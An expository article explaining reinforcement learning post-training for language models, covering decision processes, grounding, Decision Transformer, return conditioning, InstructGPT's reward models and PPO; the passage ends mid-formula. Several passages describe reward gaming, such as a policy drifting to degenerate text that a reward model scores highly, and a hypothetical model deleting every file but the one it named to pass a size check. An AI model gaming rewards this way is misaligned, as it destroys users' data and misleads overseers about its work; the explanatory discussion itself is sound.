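# Reinforcement learning as post-training for large language models, and the problem of grounding

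## The language model as predictor and as decision-maker

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, which produces a pre-trained model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or carry out tasks, a stage called post-training. Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the approach became widely known through the release of ChatGPT, whose developers based the rewards on human judgements. Since then, developers have also used rewards from programs that check a mathematical answer or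 run a piece of code.

During pre-training, a language model learns from text about doors, files and bank accounts, but it never opens a door, deletes a file or empties an account and observes the result. The problem of grounding is how to make a model's decisions depend on what actually happens in its environment. How much reinforcement learning helps with this depends largely on where the reward comes from.

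### Predicting text and imitating answers

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes as whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", punctuation marks and other linguistic symbols. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

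Predicting one token at a time is enough to give a probability to a text of any length. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, write the probability of a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_L$ as a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(x_\ell\mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1}).$$

Training minimises the sum of $-\log p(x_\ell\mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})$ over the training text. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to this loss, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss measures only how well the model predicts what people wrote, so the model can lower it by giving high probability to a false sentence that many people write.

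Lambert compares how a pre-trained model and a post-trained one respond to the same words. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a piece of gambling legislation and a remark about the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, replied with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. The pre-trained model evidently encoded the fact already, but it did not tend to answer and then stop.

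The usual first step towards that habit is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model on them, using the same next-token loss as before. For Tülu 3 they used about a million such examples, most of them written by other language models. In the study of decision-making, this procedure has an older name, behavioural cloning. Researchers record what an expert did in each situation and train a model to make those actions probable.

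Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the loss in behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, rewards agreement with the demonstrator and contains no explicit mechanism for doing better. Behavioural cloning also trains the model on situations produced by the demonstrator's actions, but in use the model meets situations produced by its own. An early mistake can lead to a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Reinforcement learning instead samples the model's own attempts and scores them.

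### States, actions and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of repeated choice. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *transition* is how the room then warms or cools, which the thermostat can influence, though it cannot change the underlying physics. The *reward* is 1 at each step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A sensible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off above it. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

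The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole attempt, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t.$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards, and $H$ is its last step. If the room starts cold and the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, the return is $0.81+0.729$, or about 1.54, with $\gamma=0.9$, and 2 with $\gamma=1$. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation is over the randomness of both the policy and the environment.

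A decision-maker often acts in a *partially observable* process, where it receives only an observation rather than the state itself, such as the reading of a faulty thermometer instead of the true temperature. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that when the state is fully visible, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so remembering the past brings no gain. Partial observability removes that guarantee because earlier observations may contain information that the latest one lacks. A language model that works through a long task with the entire record in its input is acting under partial observability.

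The thermostat in Lambert's example starts with a random policy and finds a good one by trial and error. A language model starts reinforcement learning with a policy that already writes fluent text, and developers commonly add a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving far from that policy.

### One exchange and three units of action

Suppose a user asks a model which file in a project folder is the largest, and the model replies that it is data.csv. Treating this exchange as a decision process requires choosing what counts as one action, and several choices are defensible.

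The smallest unit is the token. *From r to Q* (2024) formally defines the state as all the tokens so far, the action as one token from the vocabulary, and the transition as adding that token to the end of the sequence. In the folder example, the question is the initial state, the model's first token extends it into the next state, and so on until the reply ends and receives a score.

A coarser description treats the entire reply as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) presents both descriptions and omits the transition from the response-level one, because nothing follows the reply in a single-turn exchange. RL researchers call such a problem a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, each possible reply is an action, and the model receives a reward for the reply it chooses. The two descriptions assign the same probability to the same reply. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning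 with an Online Refiner* (2026) defines the response-level policy as the product of the token-level ones, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 as a single action.

Under either description, the environment only appends text or ends the episode, and returns a score. It does not include the folder. If data.csv is the wrong answer, the model can learn this only through the score, and nothing during the reply could have shown it which file was larger.

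Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make this point against claims that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason step by step. They identify two assumptions behind the usual token-level process: that a state is just the sequence of past actions, and that training spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens. Together, these assumptions make the problem a contextual bandit, in which the whole reply is a single action and writing its tokens does not move the model through any environment. They then argue that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RL algorithm, comes close to a simpler routine of sampling several replies, checking which are correct, and training the model to imitate the correct ones and move away from the incorrect ones. This routine performed about as well as GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown,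 an arithmetic puzzle.

Their derivation drops the KL penalty and at first assumes that each update is too small to trigger the algorithm's limit on step size, so the equivalence is approximate. Spreading the reward evenly is also a choice by the algorithm's designers, not a property of text. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, agree that a checked answer at the end of a reply makes the problem a contextual bandit, but they also describe process reward models, which score intermediate steps of reasoning. With these models, dividing a reply into smaller actions helps determine which parts deserve credit. The claim about the environment still holds, because scoring intermediate steps does not make the environment richer.

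When the model can act before it answers, the state becomes the condition of the computer it acts on. One action here is a whole turn, meaning everything the model writes before the environment responds. In its first turn, the model writes a command that lists the files by size, and the computer runs it and prints the list. In its second turn, the model names the top entry. The printed list is an observation of part of the state. The policy has to handle facts that a rule for appending text doesn't include: a listing may leave out hidden files, a large file may be in a subfolder, a mistyped command produces an error message, and a deletion changes what later commands return.

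| Unit of action | State | What the environment does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The question and the reply so far | Appends the token | One score after the last token |
| Response | The question | Ends the episode | One score for the reply |
| Turn | The condition of the computer, only partly visible | Runs the command and prints its output | A score at the end of the task, perhaps with partial scores on the way |

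*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) bases its survey on this contrast. It describes preference-based training as a single-step process with a certain outcome, and compares it with a partially observable process in which the next state is uncertain and depends on what the model did. It also divides a model's output into plain text, which does not change the environment, and structured actions, which either fetch information or change something. That division works for a terminal, but less well for conversation. Clay and colleagues observe that in a dialogue the transition depends on how the user replies, and plain text can change that reply. For this reason, they restrict their experiments to checked answers.

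Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action led to the reward. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of several turns can easily exceed 10,000 actions, counting each token as an action. The well-known RL systems for board and video games dealt with between 250 and 3,000.

The reward can come from a human or a program, whatever the unit of action. For example, a human rater can score a whole task of fifty turns, and a program can score a single sentence.

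### Policy and world model in one predictor

A record of the two-turn exchange is itself a text: question, command, listing, answer, score. A next-token predictor can therefore train on it like any other document, and what it learns depends on whose contribution each stretch of the text is. Yang and colleagues factor the probability of such a record as follows, with $\tau_{<t}$ for everything before step $t$:

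$$p(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{H}\underbrace{\mathcal{T}(s_t\mid\tau_{<t})}_{\text{dynamics}}\;\underbrace{\pi(a_t\mid\tau_{<t},s_t)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{\mathcal{R}(r_t\mid\tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)}_{\text{reward}}.$$

This is the product rule for text, with the factors grouped by what produced them. The dynamics term is the probability of what the environment returned, the policy term is the probability of what the actor did, and the reward term is the probability of the score that followed. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the training loss splits into three sums, one for each kind of term. A network that lowers the total loss by predicting every part of the record well has learned to predict commands from questions, listings from commands, and scores from answers.

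So one network can contain both a policy and a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next. The next-token probabilities form a policy over commands if the record stops after the question, and a prediction of what the computer will print if it stops after a command. Zhu makes the same argument for records that alternate observations and actions, and stresses that the two roles need neither separate networks nor separate training objectives. If the record instead puts each new observation before the action that caused it, the network learns to infer the action from its result, which engineers call inverse dynamics.

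States and actions are unusually easy to put into a common sequence when both are text, as in a terminal, where everything is already made of tokens. In robotics, a state may be an image and an action a set of motor commands, and Yang and colleagues describe the extra work of converting them into such a sequence.

Containing a world model in this sense guarantees little, however. The network learns whatever policy produced the records, good or bad, and the dynamics it learns are only as reliable as the records are varied. Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of game moves, as evidence that representations of a world can emerge from prediction alone. But Zhu warns that a model can produce plausible continuations without accurately predicting what an action will do, especially if the action is unfamiliar or the prediction covers many steps. If a model writes a command to list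 files and is asked to continue the record with no computer attached, it will write a believable list of files that do not exist.

It also matters which factors the training loss includes. Supervised fine-tuning on the actor's turns alone trains the policy term and leaves the dynamics term out. Standard policy-gradient methods, the main family of RL algorithms for language models, do much the same. They change the parameters $\theta$ of the policy in the direction

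$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat{A}(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\hat{A}$, the advantage, estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual choice in that state. Only the policy appears under the gradient, because changing the network does not change how the computer works. The computer's output still influences training, as context for later actions and through the reward, but nothing in this formula directly trains the network to predict that output.

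### Three meanings of grounding

Writers on language models use "grounding" for several different relations between a model and the world.

*Referential grounding* concerns whether words, or the vectors behind them, are about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a system that knows no language receives a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese and can only follow one string of unknown shapes to another. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) frames the question for language models as whether their states and outputs can connect to entities, properties or states of affairs beyond the model, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

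*Functional grounding* is agreement between a model's internal use of language and how its environment behaves, so that the model can use language to predict and control that environment. A model is functionally grounded in a given computer to the extent that it uses terms like "delete" and "largest file" to predict correctly what commands will do and to choose commands that achieve what the user asked. An experimenter can measure this by letting the model act.

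*Environment feedback* is grounding of the reward, which means that the reward depends on the consequences of an action rather than on somebody's opinion of it. For example, a reward for changing a program has environment feedback if it depends on whether the tests pass after the change. It lacks environment feedback if it depends on whether a reader finds the explanation of the change convincing, since that opinion may not match the result.

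A model can have one of these relations without the other. A model that already predicts terminal output very well can be trained on rewards that are only the opinion of a rater who prefers clear prose. A model can also earn rewards that depend strictly on consequences while its knowledge of the environment is limited to the one behavior that earns them.

### What to ask of a training system

An analysis of any system that trains a language model on feedback needs to start with the decision process, specifying the state, the action and the reward, and how much of the policy the pre-trained model already supplied. It then needs to establish who or what computes the reward, and from what information, because that usually reveals what the reward can miss.

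In the folder example, a human rater who sees only the final reply can miss that data.csv is not the largest file, and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A program that compares the reply with a stored answer avoids this, but it gives full marks to a lucky guess, and the stored answer can be out of date if somebody has since added a file. A program that measures the files after the model has finished checks the reply against the real state of the computer, but it would also give full marks to a model that had deleted every file except the one it named.

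## Decision Transformer and choosing actions by prediction

If one network can predict every part of a recorded attempt, it might also choose good actions by prediction alone, with no trial and error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Decision Transformer* using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. They trained it on records of video games and simulated robots rather than on text. The states were screen images or measurements of a robot's body, the actions were game controls or motor commands, and the rewards came from the game or simulator during the attempts. Training was offline, meaning the network learned from a fixed dataset and did not act until the researchers tested it.

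### Asking for a return

Behavioural cloning on such records would copy the bad players along with the good ones. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled every step with its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt:

$$\hat{R}_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

Decision Transformer represents each trajectory as a sequence that lists the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at each step, in that order, and trains a network to predict each action from a window of the preceding entries. The loss covers only the actions, because predicting the states and returns as well did not improve performance. Since the return-to-go comes before the action, the network learns what players did in attempts that went on to earn that much reward.

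At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the user enters a desired return instead. Suppose the user asks for 90. The network produces an action, the environment gives a reward of 10 and a new state, and the program lowers the target to 80 before the next action.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with random walks on a small graph, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the walker reaches a goal. From the same node, one recorded walk might take three steps and another eleven, for returns of −3 and −11. Conditioning the model on a return of −3 makes it more likely to choose the first step of the shorter walk. The training data doesn't need to include expert walks, as long as some of the random ones turned out well.

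*RvS* (2021) places this method in a wider family called reinforcement learning via supervised learning, in which a policy learns to predict actions from the current state and an outcome. The outcome can be a return or a goal, such as a place to reach.

### Scores, and a simpler rival

The main competitor in 2021 was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the future return of each action and deliberately errs on the low side. Chen and colleagues reported these scores, among others:

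| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, an Atari game (professional player = 100) | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert, an Atari game (professional player = 100) | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Simulated walking and running, average of nine datasets (expert = 100) | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 random attempts as data | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |

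In Key-to-Door, the player earns a reward for reaching a door in the third room only if it picked up a key in the first. CQL has to carry the value of the key backwards through many steps, whereas Decision Transformer's return-to-go label marks successful attempts from their first step. Decision Transformer's lead on the walking tasks is less certain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) lists the same 74.7 for Decision Transformer but 77.6 for CQL, which puts CQL ahead.

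Chen and colleagues also compared Decision Transformer with a much simpler method, which clones only the best part of the data. On the robot tasks, cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. On Atari, where they used only 1% of the available data, cloning the best 10% did badly (28.5 on Breakout), so Decision Transformer did benefit from the weaker attempts there.

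Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, returned to this comparison for tasks that give their whole reward at the end. A small ordinary network that cloned only the top 10% of attempts averaged 78.2 on the walking tasks, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. The gap is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so it does not establish that cloning is better. But the cloning network had about half as many parameters and trained about three times as fast. Omori and colleagues suggest that the larger network gained so little because, when the only reward is a final success or failure, the return label just identifies which attempts were good, and filtering the data does this too.

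### Trajectory Transformer

Janner and colleagues trained a network to predict states and rewards as well as actions. Their Trajectory Transformer turns each number in a robot's state and action into a token. If the state has $N$ numbers and the action has $M$, one time step takes $N+M+1$ tokens, including one for the reward. The same network serves as both a policy and a world model, and the researchers used both to plan.

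Janner and colleagues' planner adapts *beam search*, a procedure used with language models to find probable sentences. Beam search keeps several partial sequences, extends each, and discards those with the lowest scores. The planner scores each imagined sequence by its predicted rewards so far plus a prediction of the return still to come, rather than by its probability. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then the planner starts again from the new state. Because the candidate actions come from the network's predictions, the search tends to stay near recorded behaviour. A search that could pick any action might find one for which the network wrongly predicts a high reward.

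On a simulated humanoid, the network's predictions over 100 steps looked the same as real trajectories, but the researchers could not get a standard model to predict accurately for more than a few dozen steps. The better version of the planner averaged 78.9 on the walking tasks, slightly above both Decision Transformer and CQL. The planner could take several seconds to choose an action, which is too slow to control most physical systems in real time.

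A larger difference appeared in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and the dataset lacks complete routes. Suppose one record leads from A to B and earns no reward, and another leads from B to the goal. A network that predicts actions from returns has no successful record that starts at A, so a request for success at A matches nothing in its data. Value-based methods can join the two records because they learn from the second that B is valuable, then give credit to any step that leads to B. Decision Transformer scored 0 on all four of the medium and large mazes. Janner and colleagues scored between 60 and 100 on these mazes, but only after they guided their search with action values from a separate value-based method. Joining records in this way is usually called *stitching*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the inability to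 do it "the central limitation" of predicting actions from returns.

### When a high return was luck

Most of these test environments are nearly deterministic, so the same actions from the same state lead to nearly the same result. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this near-determinism hides a serious fault in return conditioning.

Consider one choice between a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The expected value of the gamble is $0.05\times 10=0.5$, half that of the safe action. Suppose the recorded players chose each action half the time. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to write the policy that return conditioning produces. For a single choice with a few possible returns, the rule is

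$$P(a\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid a)\,P(a)}{P(R)}.$$

Given a return of 10, the gamble has probability $0.05\times 0.5/0.025=1$ and the safe action has probability 0. A network that predicts the records perfectly will therefore gamble every time it is conditioned on a return of 10, and its average return will be 0.5. The same would happen if only one recorded player in a thousand had gambled, because nobody earned 10 any other way. To choose well, the network would need the average return after each action, including the attempts that earned nothing.

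Asking for 1 instead of 10 would select the safe action here, but the user would have to know in advance that 1 is the best reliable result. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the right target is unknown, searching for it can add considerably to the tuning work. Sometimes no target works. In an example by Paster and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, but one of the gambles also gives 1 half the time and averages −2.5 because of its heavy losses. Recorded players choose the safe action and this gamble equally often. Two-thirds of the attempts that received 1 therefore come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble, so a policy that copies them averages $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)$, or about −0.17. More data does not change these proportions.

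Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy of this kind can reliably reach a target only if the environment's transition probabilities are the same in the records that reached the target as in the full data. The gambling example violates this condition because the chance of winning is 0.05 in the full data but 1 among the gamblers who won 10.

Their fix, ESPER, first sorts the trajectories into groups that reflect the player's actions but do not help a second network predict the environment's random results. It then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its group and trains a Decision Transformer on those averages. In the gamble that pays 10, all the gamblers would form one group with an average return of 0.5, whether they won or lost, so a request for a return of 1 would select the safe action. On a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048,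 where random tiles appear after each move, ESPER won 81% of games, against 57% for ordinary return conditioning and 70% for CQL. ESPER depends on a good enough model of the environment, and its two opposed networks can be sensitive to training settings.

A more direct fix is to estimate each action's average return and choose the action with the highest, as value-based methods do. CQL, one such method, chose correctly in the gambling test. Adding a search over predicted outcomes isn't enough on its own. Trajectory Transformer's planner scores whole predicted sequences, including the environment's responses, so a lucky response can count in favour of an action unless the search has already discarded that response as improbable.

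### Actions as false evidence

A predictor can also go wrong because the people it learned from knew more than the records show. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert learns where the prize is and always opens the correct box, but the records contain only the choice and the result.

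A predictor trained on these records gives each box a probability of 0.5. If the record shows that the expert opened box 1, the predictor predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. If the predictor itself picks box 1 at random and adds "box 1" to its record, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion* because the predictor treats its own random choice as evidence about the world, as if an informed expert had made it.

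The remedy is to treat the predictor's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causal inference, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of a result $o$ after someone sees action $a$ happen, and $P(o\mid do(a))$ is its probability after someone makes $a$ happen from outside. With $\theta$ for the location of the prize,

$$P(o\mid do(a))=\sum_{\theta}P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

The formula keeps the original probabilities of $\theta$, so choosing box 1 does not change the estimate of where the prize is, and the predicted chance of a prize stays at 0.5. The box's contents, once revealed, still count as evidence.

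The mistake can prevent a predictor from learning over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues modelled a gambling machine with five arms, in which the best arm pays off with probability 0.75 and each other arm with probability 0.25. Their expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If the predictor pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08. A predictor that treats the pull as an expert's choice instead raises it to 0.33, because an expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, and this outweighs the evidence from the loss. In sample runs of twenty rounds, two of the three predictors that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated their actions as interventions moved towards the best arm.

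Ortega and colleagues train a network to behave this way by letting it choose and act, then asking an expert who knows the hidden facts what the right action would have been. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's action. A stored dataset does not contain the expert's answer once the network's actions differ from the recorded ones, and in 2021 they described learning from such data alone as an open problem. The delusion matters little when the observations already reveal what the expert knew.

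### Compounding error

Imitation can fail even when the expert has no hidden knowledge, because one mistake can take the network into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of error at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error. On average, it will spend about 0.5 steps off course in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore makes the expected number of steps off course about seventy times as large, although the network's accuracy in situations the expert encountered is 99% in both cases.

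One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the correct actions for the situations the learner reaches. Ortega and colleagues propose similar training, but they point out that a learner that predicted the expert's actions perfectly would gain little from DAgger. Self-delusion, by contrast, would remain however large the network and however much data it had, because the records never contained the missing information.

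### What this means for a language model

A pre-trained model learns largely from records of people's actions, and those people often knew things that they did not write down. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that does not know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text that the model uses to predict the next words. People who state a name plainly in writing usually have reason to believe it is correct, so the model becomes more likely to keep treating Maxwell as the author. A model working at a terminal could make a similar mistake by writing a command to delete a folder and then predicting from that command that the folder was not needed.

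Prompting a language model for the work of successful people is similar to return conditioning. If the prompt asks for the trades of an investor who made a fortune in a year, the model may produce the trades of someone who took a large risk and was lucky.

Douglas and colleagues describe another problem, caused by records that mix good and bad decision-makers. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players chose at random, a quarter of those who started with diamonds won, against half of those who started with hearts. A predictor asked for a winning game therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time. If it started with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win, but its first choice reflects how often the recorded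 players failed to do so.

Retraining the predictor on its own winning games corrects this. When the predictor itself plays, it wins every game it starts with diamonds, so it starts with diamonds half the time after one round of retraining, two-thirds after the second, and four-fifths after the third. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining makes the predictor approach the best policy and removes self-delusion. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves language models partly for this reason. Their experiments used Decision Transformers in simple games, so this explanation remains a hypothesis for language models.

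Trial and error produces records of the model's own actions. These actions were based only on information available to the model, so they do not reflect an expert's hidden knowledge. The records include losing gambles as well as winning ones, and the situations that follow the model's mistakes. Trial and error requires an environment that responds to the model's actions and a reward that reflects the response. The predictor would not learn from practice which box contains the prize, but about half of its attempts would end with a frog, and after retraining on all of them it would no longer predict a prize every time.

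## InstructGPT and rewards learned from human comparisons

Learning by trial and error needs a reward, which games and simulators supply, but nobody knows how to write a program that scores a short story or a summary well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took the reward from human judgements instead. They started with GPT-3, a pre-trained model from OpenAI, and produced InstructGPT, a group of models that follow written instructions. Their method is the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

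### From robot clips to written replies

The method began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define. Raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips.

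The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. They also had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward network sometimes learned only part of the goal from the early clips. The Pong player then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely.

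OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang and colleagues extended it to almost anything that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. They hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and trained models in three stages.

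The contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses to prompts, and the researchers used about 13,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning. After one pass through the data, the model started getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. The researchers still trained it for 16 passes because raters preferred the results.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine model responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

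In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, or about eight per prompt. The reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used these scores to adjust the model. This stage needed no new human labels, and for the largest model it took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

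### Turning choices into a score

A rater chooses between two responses, but reinforcement learning needs a score for one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other, connects the two. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

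Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices raters made. If the preferred response already scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises its score relative to the other response. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

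The formula assigns one score to each response, even though raters' preferences differed. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time. To test how much the scores depended on particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72% of the choices of contractors in their training groups and 70% of those in the remaining group. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have.

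### The objective and its penalty

The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. If a response is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, its penalty is $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much a given change in the policy must increase the reward to offset the penalty.

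The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what raters compared, and a policy can drift towards text that scores well without being good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives samples from a model trained on an automated sentiment reward without the penalty. One begins "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Raters gave poor marks to models trained with $\beta=0$ and to models trained with $\beta=2$, which the penalty kept almost unchanged.

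### How PPO changes the model

No one can compute the expected reward exactly, because there are too many possible responses. PPO, a policy-gradient method, therefore samples responses and weights each one by its advantage over the policy's average.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 0.40, so the advantages are −0.40, 0.60 and 2.60. If the network has one adjustable score per response, which it converts into probabilities, the average update to each score is proportional to the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.28, 0.15 and 0.13. The best response has by far the largest advantage, but at first its score rises slightly less than that of the response with reward 1, because the policy samples it only one time in twenty.

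A real response consists of many tokens, and the reward model scores it only once, at the end. Ouyang and colleagues charged the KL penalty at every token and added the score at the last one. To decide how much credit each token deserves, PPO uses a second network, the value function $V$, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a partly written response. With $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$, and without discounting, the surprise at that token is

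$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose a three-token response ends with a score of 2, and the value estimates before its tokens were 1.0, 0.4 and 1.8. Without the KL penalty, the surprises are −0.6, 1.4 and 0.2. If PPO used these directly as advantages, it would treat the first token as a mistake that the second corrected. It could instead subtract each estimate from the final score, which gives 1.0, 1.6 and 0.2 and credits all three tokens. In practice, a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the two calculations. GRPO has no value function and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

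Sampling responses is expensive, so it is useful to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the samples come from a policy that no longer exists, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated updates on the same data often change the policy destructively. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ between an action's current probability and its probability when sampled, and maximises

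$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

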